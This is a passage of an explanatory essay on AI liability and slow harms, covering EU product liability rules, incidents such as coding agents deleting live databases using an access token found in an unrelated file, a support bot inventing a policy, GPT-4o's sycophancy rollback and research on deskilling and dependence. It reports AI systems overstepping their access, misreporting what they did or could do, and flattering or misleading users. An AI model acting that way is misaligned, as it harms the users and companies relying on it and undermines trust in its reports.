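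Under the new Directive, victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The long-stop period is still normally ten years from the product's release, but it is 25 years if someone could not sue within ten because a personal injury was slow to appear.

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January 2027 and a user learns in 2045 that it gave her a psychiatric illness. She would have until 2048 to sue. If she found out only in 2053, she would be too late, because the 25-year limit would have expired in January 2052. Bunker, the Indiana asbestos worker, would have missed this deadline too.

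A software update that substantially modifies a product restarts the long-stop period for the modified product. A company that keeps making such updates to its chatbot may therefore remain exposed to claims for longer, but a victim who relies on the later date would have to link the injury to the later version.

The Directive also gives companies a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test covers both the time of release and the period when the manufacturer still controlled the product. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers therefore may not be able to rely on the state of knowledge at launch if scientists discover the defect while the company still controls the chatbot. The defence is still easier to use for harms that nobody has studied. EU countries can restrict or remove it under certain conditions.

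Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim shows that this is likely. The company can rebut the presumption. These rules could make it much easier to attribute a psychiatric injury to a chatbot.

The Directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own, though other laws may. A user whose chatbot dependence led to clinical depression could therefore have a claim. The accountant who had become worse at spotting bad arguments could not claim under the Directive, however soon she sued, unless a doctor could diagnose her loss as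 an injury.

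## Faults in deployed AI that show within days

Many faults in AI products become apparent within days, long before anyone considers suing. When the lag is this short, even a very small reputational rent gives a company reason to fix the fault, and several companies have responded within hours or days.

### Four faults that customers or readers caught

In April 2025, programmers who used Cursor, an AI coding assistant, found that switching devices logged them out. When they wrote to customer support, "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy. "Sam" was a chatbot, and there was no new policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, mentions reports of cancelled subscriptions. The company took three hours to correct the claim, according to CX Network, and a co-founder apologised.

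Three months later, a coding agent made by Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a "code freeze", when nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin complained publicly on 18 July. Replit's chief executive replied on 20 July, calling the deletion unacceptable and offering a refund (SFist, 2025). Replit began separating customers' development databases from their live ones so that an agent could not repeat the mistake. The company also improved its tools for restoring data and planned a mode in which the agent could only discuss changes (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had recovered his data by hand, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

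Replit's fix did not protect customers of other companies. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database and its backups from the cloud host, Railway, in nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that could not see their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding records from payments and emails.

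Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. It already delayed deletions by 48 hours when a customer made them through its website, but not when a program sent the command directly. Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway extended the delay to direct commands that week. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The company that hosted the data made the change, which fits Tsoy's point that the provider of a model does not suffer the accidents directly.

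Invented citations in a report by the accounting firm Deloitte took longer to surface. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the firm, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system behind automated welfare penalties. The final report was dated 4 July 2025, and seven weeks later a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found references in it to works that did not exist, including two books credited to a real legal scholar. Emails in the department's *Documents released under FOI* show that Deloitte had used generative AI to complete citations and summarise a court case, and accepted that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department demanded its final instalment back, and CFO Dive confirms that Deloitte repaid over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract. Deloitte (2025) apologised for not following proper review processes.

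The department had not noticed the false references and learned of them because an outsider knew the literature well enough to be suspicious. People can only document faults that somebody spotted, so these cases can't show what share of AI errors customers catch.

### What buyers notice about reliability

In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, complained that it had become forgetful and less capable, which is some evidence that buyers care about reliability. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes, which it describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

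| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to give faster answers | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic's own tests had not initially reproduced the problems. Broader tests later showed that the instruction to be brief had lowered performance by 3% on one evaluation. The company credited its users with finding the faults, reset their usage limits and promised wider testing and more gradual releases.

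Some customers told reporters that they had cancelled, and an executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Customers could switch to a competing product from OpenAI. But *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) gives no count of the cancellations, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025. The complaints evidently worried the company, but their effect on sales is unknown.

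Nolan also quotes figures from Veracode, a code-security company, which tested how often models introduce a security flaw when they write code. Claude Opus 4.7, released that April, did so in 52% of tasks, and two earlier Claude models in 51% and 50%. These rates differ by at most two percentage points, which suggests that Claude's rate had stayed about the same, though Nolan treats the figures as a sign of the recent decline. OpenAI's models introduced flaws in around 30% of tasks, so a lower rate was technically possible.

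A programmer notices within minutes that an assistant has lost track of its task, but a security flaw may lie in working software for years before an attacker finds it, and novices may never recognise it. This could explain why Anthropic's customers forced a quick change in how often the assistant lost track, while security flaws hardly changed. The evidence is thin, since Veracode sells products that find such flaws and its test tasks may not resemble ordinary programming. Customers may also have known about the flaws and preferred Claude for other reasons.

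### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too heavily. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval by agreeing with people and praising them. OpenAI published a short explanation right after the withdrawal and a longer one on 2 May.

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains such updates. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of data and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things such as whether an answer is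 correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI also changed how it used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 90% of the total score and user feedback the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the main signal makes up 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

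The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests before release, including the standard evaluations. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said users of this version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back every day.

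The doubts came from staff who tried the model by hand. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. When it had to choose, OpenAI relied on good numbers rather than a few experts' impressions.

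OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately posted examples of absurd praise. ChatGPT told one of them that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more worrying case, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

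Users liked the update in the test and hated it days later, possibly because a compliment that is pleasant at first becomes irritating by the twentieth reply. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The users who complained may also have differed from those in the test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the outcry to OpenAI's most vocal users, and many of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week may not have minded the flattery. If so, OpenAI was responding more to bad publicity than to its typical customer.

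### The version that OpenAI restored

The replacement, a late-March update known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too flattering. But OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Users got rid of HH in less than a week, but a less flattering default model, GPT-5, did not arrive until August.

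Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not say which version each person used, and a collection of cases cannot show how many crises would have happened anyway. But HH was available for only a few days, so it can't have been responsible for conversations that lasted weeks or months. If flattery contributed to those, most of it must have come from versions that had not caused a public outcry.

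Complaints therefore led OpenAI to reduce the excessive flattery that users disliked, but a milder form remained. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help where people come to resent flattery. It would help less with someone who grows dependent on a chatbot and remains satisfied with it for years.

### Whether quick fixes also reduce slow harms

Fast feedback may also protect people from slow harms, because the same training shapes all of a model's answers. If clients demand refunds over invented citations, a company that trains its model to stop inventing them may also make it more honest with users who never check its answers. Similarly, a company that measures flattery to avoid another embarrassment may reduce subtle flattery as well as the ridiculous kind.

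The argument is strongest when a company changes how it trains or tests every later model. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even if the A/B results were good. If it keeps that commitment, a failure lasting a few days in April 2025 will have led to a lasting check on behaviour that users might never complain about.

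GPT-5 gives the argument partial support. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o with the help of Stanford psychiatrists and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. However, it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. The improvement was therefore clearer for acute distress than for problems that build up gradually. The April complaints do not fully explain the improvement, since OpenAI had by then also received disturbing emails from users and studied their emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

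Many quick fixes leave the model's training unchanged. Railway delayed deletions, Replit separated its databases, and Anthropic mostly restored old settings. These were sensible repairs, and Railway's also protects customers from human mistakes. But an agent prone to destructive shortcuts is still prone to them when someone connects it to another company's system.

Sometimes users resist a change that makes a product safer. Some complained that GPT-5 was cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and OpenAI let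 customers choose a friendlier personality. Customer feedback had pushed OpenAI to make ChatGPT less flattering in April but was pushing it to make ChatGPT warmer by October, though the friendlier option did not necessarily undo the safety work.

Fixing visible errors could increase the harm from the remaining ones if people respond by checking less. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its citations wrong and a researcher checks 90% of them. About 0.5% of her citations will be errors that she misses. If the error rate falls to 1% and she trusts the chatbot enough to check only 20%, the figure rises to 0.8%. She would be happier with the improved product and have less reason to complain about it.

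## Experiments and usage studies on slow harms to users

A researcher who checks fewer citations as her chatbot improves may be losing a habit she needs while growing happier with the product. Whether customers can push a company to prevent that kind of harm depends on whether using AI causes a lasting loss and whether users' immediate reactions give any warning of it. Experiments can test both. If people dislike the version that harms them, their complaints may be enough to make the company act, but if they prefer it, a company that follows its ratings will make the harm worse.

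### Pupils and programmers who learn with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes spent four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 on topics that made up roughly 15% of the term's mathematics. Some pupils practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and guided pupils with hints instead of simply giving them answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

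KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test they took on their own. Pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems, and their test scores matched those of pupils without AI.

The hints therefore prevented most of the damage, but the large improvement in practice produced no extra learning that the test could detect. A school that chose software by practice scores would have preferred either chatbot to a textbook and would have missed that one of them harmed learning. The GPT Base pupils had learned less than their classmates over a few lessons, but the experiment doesn't show whether they caught up later.

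Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none had used before. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, which is about 15% of the available marks, although the paper gives the gap as 17%.

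The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into and fixed more errors. Programmers need the same error-finding skill to check AI-written code.

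Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, compared with 39% for the four who had the assistant write all their code. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the high scorers may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

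Both groups enjoyed the work, but the programmers without AI rated their learning higher, so in this case the ratings did contain a warning. Only the researchers could see it, because each participant had worked either with AI or without it, not both. A programmer who rated her learning at five out of seven could not know that she might have rated it six without the assistant.

The quiz came right after the tasks, so it measured how much people learned that day rather than how much they would remember a year later. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research through the company's fellowship programme. Evidently, AI developers sometimes support research that could make their own kind of product look bad.

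### Doctors before and after AI assistance

Some of the best evidence on losing an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths, such as adenomas, that might turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

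A fall of six percentage points could mean that some patients went home with growths that the same doctors would once have caught. But Budzyń and colleagues did not choose the timing at random, so a different mix of patients or the time of year may explain some of the drop. The drop remained after they adjusted for other factors.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

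| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. The adjustment almost eliminated the inexperienced doctors' apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3%.

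This result is reassuring but leaves room for a modest effect. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after using AI were 0.93 times the original odds, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The Polish and Norwegian studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI while their centres were using it routinely, whereas the Norwegian doctors had gone back to working without it and may have readjusted.

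In a more favourable result, also from Poland, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies on their own. The study included only six doctors. The colonoscopy research gives some reason to worry that using AI may weaken established skills, but it does not settle the question.

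A doctor doesn't know about the growths she has missed, so she can be satisfied with the software without realizing that she is getting worse at finding them. Pedersen and colleagues could check for such a decline because Norway keeps a national registry of what doctors find.

### A month with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

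By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain either change.

In a trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The trial controlled for people's initial loneliness and dependence but did not randomly assign how much they used the chatbot. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result, so the trial can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness.

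The comparison between voice and text is somewhat firmer because participants were randomly assigned. At equal daily use, voice users were less emotionally dependent than text users, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the expressive one. These differences are small, and they shrank among heavy users. The expressive voice also kept people talking for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, an effect that a comparison at equal use leaves out.

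A company that judged these versions by time spent would have picked the expressive voice and counted the heaviest users as its biggest success. Measuring trust would also have misled the company, because participants who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it. Time spent and trust may rise because a product is useful or because people are finding it hard to do without, and a company can't tell which from either measure.

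### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people prefer flattering advice that affects their judgement. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit forum posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

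They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, the people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about half a point higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

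A developer that trained its model on those ratings would therefore make it flatter users more and leave them less willing to make up with their friends. Users objected when GPT-4o flattered them absurdly in April 2025, but many participants in these experiments described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". When people were told that the advice came from an AI system, they trusted it less than supposedly human advice, but it changed their views just as much.

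The experiments measured intentions after a single session, so it is unknown whether participants were still unwilling to apologise a month later. The experiments also had no neutral model because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. Without that comparison, some of the gap could come from the disapproving model, which may have made people doubt themselves and annoyed them.

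Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their results support the part of that claim about users, but they did not observe how companies make decisions, and OpenAI did withdraw the April update even though it had tested well with users.

### What Claude's users approve of

Experiments on volunteers can't show how often such harms happen in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations so that researchers did not have to read private messages.

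The team looked for conversations that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call all three "situational disempowerment". Under their definition, losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In an extreme example, Claude told users that everyday events proved people were conspiring against them. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of this kind daily. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle,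 but under 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. As in the flattery experiments, users gave better immediate ratings to interactions that could harm them.

Some users who had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted quickly changed their minds, and came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But most users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still held it when the conversation ended. A badly judged message gets a reply within hours, while someone with a false belief about a secret conspiracy may never see it tested in a way they would accept.

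People's approval can also shape later models, as with GPT-4o. Developers often train models using a reward signal from a preference model, which learns from people's choices between answers. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It still sometimes preferred answers with a greater risk of disempowering the user, and did not reliably discourage such answers.

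Several things could weaken these findings. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Claude's classifications were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Some users may also sincerely want to hand over a decision, as patients often do with a doctor. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude, its users or the group who gave ratings had changed.

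### Shared knowledge and similar answers

Epistemic erosion could harm a society even if every user benefits. Suppose 100 people independently estimate the cost of a bridge, and each is typically wrong by 10%. Their errors partly cancel out, so the average of their estimates is typically wrong by 1%. Now suppose they all consult the same chatbot, which halves each person's typical error to 5% but leads them to share some of the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the typical error of the average rises from 1% to about 3.6%.

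None of the 100 people would have reason to complain. The group does worse only if it combines their opinions, as markets, juries and elections do in different ways, and the chatbot makes their errors similar enough. If the correlation between their errors were 0.02, the group would do slightly better with the chatbot. How similar AI makes people's writing and opinions is therefore an important empirical question. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent AI-written messages word for word, and they mention reports that British members of parliament appear to use AI for speeches. But people who use similar wording don't necessarily hold similar opinions.

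Chatbots may also reduce what people add to public knowledge. When a programmer asks a question on the public website Stack Overflow, others can find the answer later, but a chatbot's answer normally stays in a private conversation. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a natural experiment by Shan and Qiu on voluntary contributions to Stack Overflow. Posts are easy to count, but a fall in posting would not prove that programmers knew less, since chatbots may answer routine questions well.

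In models of "knowledge collapse", such losses compound. People rely on AI systems trained on published human work, so they publish less of their own. Later systems then have less to learn from, and unusual knowledge that few people wrote down disappears first.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how slowly this might happen. Suppose a public archive holds 100,000 useful answers. Each year, 10% of them go out of date and volunteers add 10,000 new ones, so the total stays constant. If chatbots halve volunteers' contributions, the archive eventually shrinks to 50,000 answers, but it still holds 95,000 after one year and about 80,000 after five. A customer comparing this year's chatbot with last year's would hardly notice the loss, particularly if the newer model was better in other ways.

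The conclusion assumes that nothing replaces the volunteers. AI developers could pay experts to write new material, AI systems could produce reliable knowledge themselves, and volunteers with AI tools might contribute more than before. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid running out of good training data, but this incentive is weakened because a company that pays for a public archive also helps its competitors.

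Kulveit and colleagues (2025) take the worry about society much further in their "gradual disempowerment" argument, which Sharma and colleagues summarise. In this argument, AI systems become better at work and at producing culture, so they outcompete people and displace them from important roles. As economies and cultures come to depend less on people, people find it harder to keep them in line with human values. For example, workers can't put pressure on an employer by striking if the employer doesn't need them.

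Sharma and colleagues add a possible earlier stage, in which people working with AI outcompete people working without it. If these human-AI teams produce work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, a growing share of the economy could drift away from what anyone wants.

Critics can reply that people's influence does not come only from their work. Pensioners vote, own shares and defend their interests effectively without jobs. AI could also give ordinary people more of a voice. A chatbot could draft an objection to clearing a local forest for someone too busy to write one, though Sharma and colleagues use a similar example to show that the draft might misstate the person's views. Because the process would be gradual, voters might also have time to notice it and change the law.

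The disagreement is largely about whether votes and property would still protect people once AI systems did most of the work of governments and companies. Experiments lasting a few weeks can't settle that. Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, an AI company has little commercial reason to act, because replacing workers is usually lawful and no court could trace a society's loss of influence to one product.

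### Why the cause becomes harder to prove

The feared harms would take years, but most of these studies were short, and several had no comparison group that did not use AI.

| Study | Length of AI use studied | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Four lessons | Pupils without AI |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Programmers without AI |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Three months | The same doctors earlier |
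| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Other chatbot users |
| Cheng and colleagues | One reply or conversation | Users of a disapproving adviser |
| Sharma and colleagues | One conversation at a time | Other conversations |

A longer study of a chatbot would be difficult because developers keep replacing their models. Fang and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin both tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026, the month after Shen and Tamkin's paper came out. Researchers can still contact the participants in ten years, but the participants will have used many other models by then. Pedersen and colleagues avoided this problem because they were studying a medical device, and their trial used a single version of the software from November 2021 to June 2025.

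People who don't use AI are also becoming harder to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers told not to use AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning in the next pilot, about 25% still did. The researchers got a clean comparison only after they moved to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens. Such checks are feasible for an hour-long study but hardly for one lasting ten years.

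If AI users in the comparison group suffer the full effect, the difference that researchers measure is

*D* = *E* × (1 − *s*)

Here *E* is the true effect of using AI and *s* is the share of the comparison group that uses it. Suppose AI lowers scores on a reasoning test by 10 points. If 35% of the comparison group uses AI, the measured difference is 6.5 points. If 90% does, the difference is one point, and researchers need about 100 times as many participants to detect it with the same confidence as they would if nobody in the comparison group used AI. They could look for the few people who never use AI, but those people may be unusual in other ways.

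AI can also affect people who never use a chatbot. FutureEd describes a draft paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, which has not been peer reviewed and reports on an experiment with 193 teachers and over 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Sungu, one of the researchers, thinks that teachers are using AI to produce lesson plans and homework with very little input of their own, and that the results are not good enough. If he is right, pupils who avoid AI are not a clean comparison group, because they may be learning from AI-generated worksheets.

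Researchers can still study slow harms by testing people's skills before a new tool arrives, or by paying a random group of users to give it up for several months. The second method may underestimate a lasting loss, because people who have lost a skill may not regain it in that time. AI developers already run A/B tests, and a company could, with users' consent, keep some participants on a less flattering version for a year and compare their judgement and relationships with those of the other participants. This would measure the harm done by the extra flattery, but not any harm that both versions cause.

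## Evidence on catastrophes that have not yet happened

A developer can measure the effects of flattery by giving some users a less flattering chatbot for a year, but nobody can run a similar experiment on catastrophes. Companies, customers and insurers have to judge the risk of a catastrophe from weaker evidence, such as years without one and smaller failures.

### What a clean record proves

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the probability of an event that has not yet occurred. If *n* independent trials pass without the event, one can be 95% confident that its probability in each trial is at most about 3/*n*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons and credited it to a 1983 paper by Hanley.

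If the chance of the event in one trial is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a lucky run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Solving this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is good when *n* is above 30.

Suppose AI developers have together accumulated 300 model-years (one model in use for one year) without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 3/300, so the record is still consistent with a 1% risk per model each year. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Eypasch applied the same rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper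 limits on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% per operation.

The upper limit is not an estimate of the true risk, which may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit in decisions out of caution may lead to worse results. A new spelling checker with 30 trouble-free uses would have a limit of 10%, so a company that ranked its products by this limit would spend most on whatever it had tested least. The paper recommends starting from everything already known about the risk and then updating on the observed record.

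Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that each AI model has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe per year, and an 80% chance that the models carry no such risk. The 20% estimate should fall only to about 18% after ten model-years without a catastrophe, but to about 1.2% after 300.

Which of these applies depends on how many of the 300 model-years are relevant, since an old model's record is weak evidence about a more capable one. If only ten come from models as capable as the next release, the exact upper limit for that release is about 26% a year.

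The trials may also depend on one another. If no skilled terrorist sought help from any AI model in a given year, that alone could explain why 100 models all went the year without a catastrophe. Those 100 model-years would then provide little more evidence of safety than one model-year.

### How people judge dangers they have not met

Managers don't usually calculate confidence limits, and may rely on how earlier releases went. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested how people choose when they learn the odds from past outcomes. In the experiment, 100 students in Israel each faced three of six problems, and each problem was a choice between two gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others saw a button for each gamble and could press it as often as they liked to see sample results, before choosing one gamble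 to play for money.

In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. Among those who read the odds, 36% took it, compared with 72% of those who had learned from the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

The students who used the buttons typically stopped after about 15 presses in total, so many saw the rare result less often than its odds implied, or never saw it. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 others. Recent results also had more influence than earlier ones. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

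Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than unlucky sampling can explain. Other researchers have suggested that unlucky sampling explains the whole effect. The dispute hardly matters for an unprecedented catastrophe, since no manager's sample contains one.

The experiment differs greatly from a decision to release an AI model. A loss of 32 points cost a student 64 cents, and a large company can hire people to estimate risks that its managers have never experienced. Written estimates may even lead managers to give rare events too much weight, as people who read the odds tend to do. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this difference between reading the odds and relying on experience could lead parents and doctors to disagree about a vaccine. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure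 after the vaccination, while few doctors have ever seen one. At an AI company, a product manager who has overseen ten safe launches may disagree in a similar way with a researcher who has written a report on how the eleventh could go wrong. The experiment doesn't show whose view would decide the launch.

Near misses may not correct the product manager's optimism. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager about as highly when the manager's decisions led to a near miss as when they led to a success, but differently when they led to a failure. In further studies, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

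Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt less endangered after a near miss, without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Feeling safer can be reasonable if the near miss shows that a system can cope with trouble. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied situations such as an approaching hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. People became complacent when they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but were more willing to take precautions when they saw it as one that almost did.

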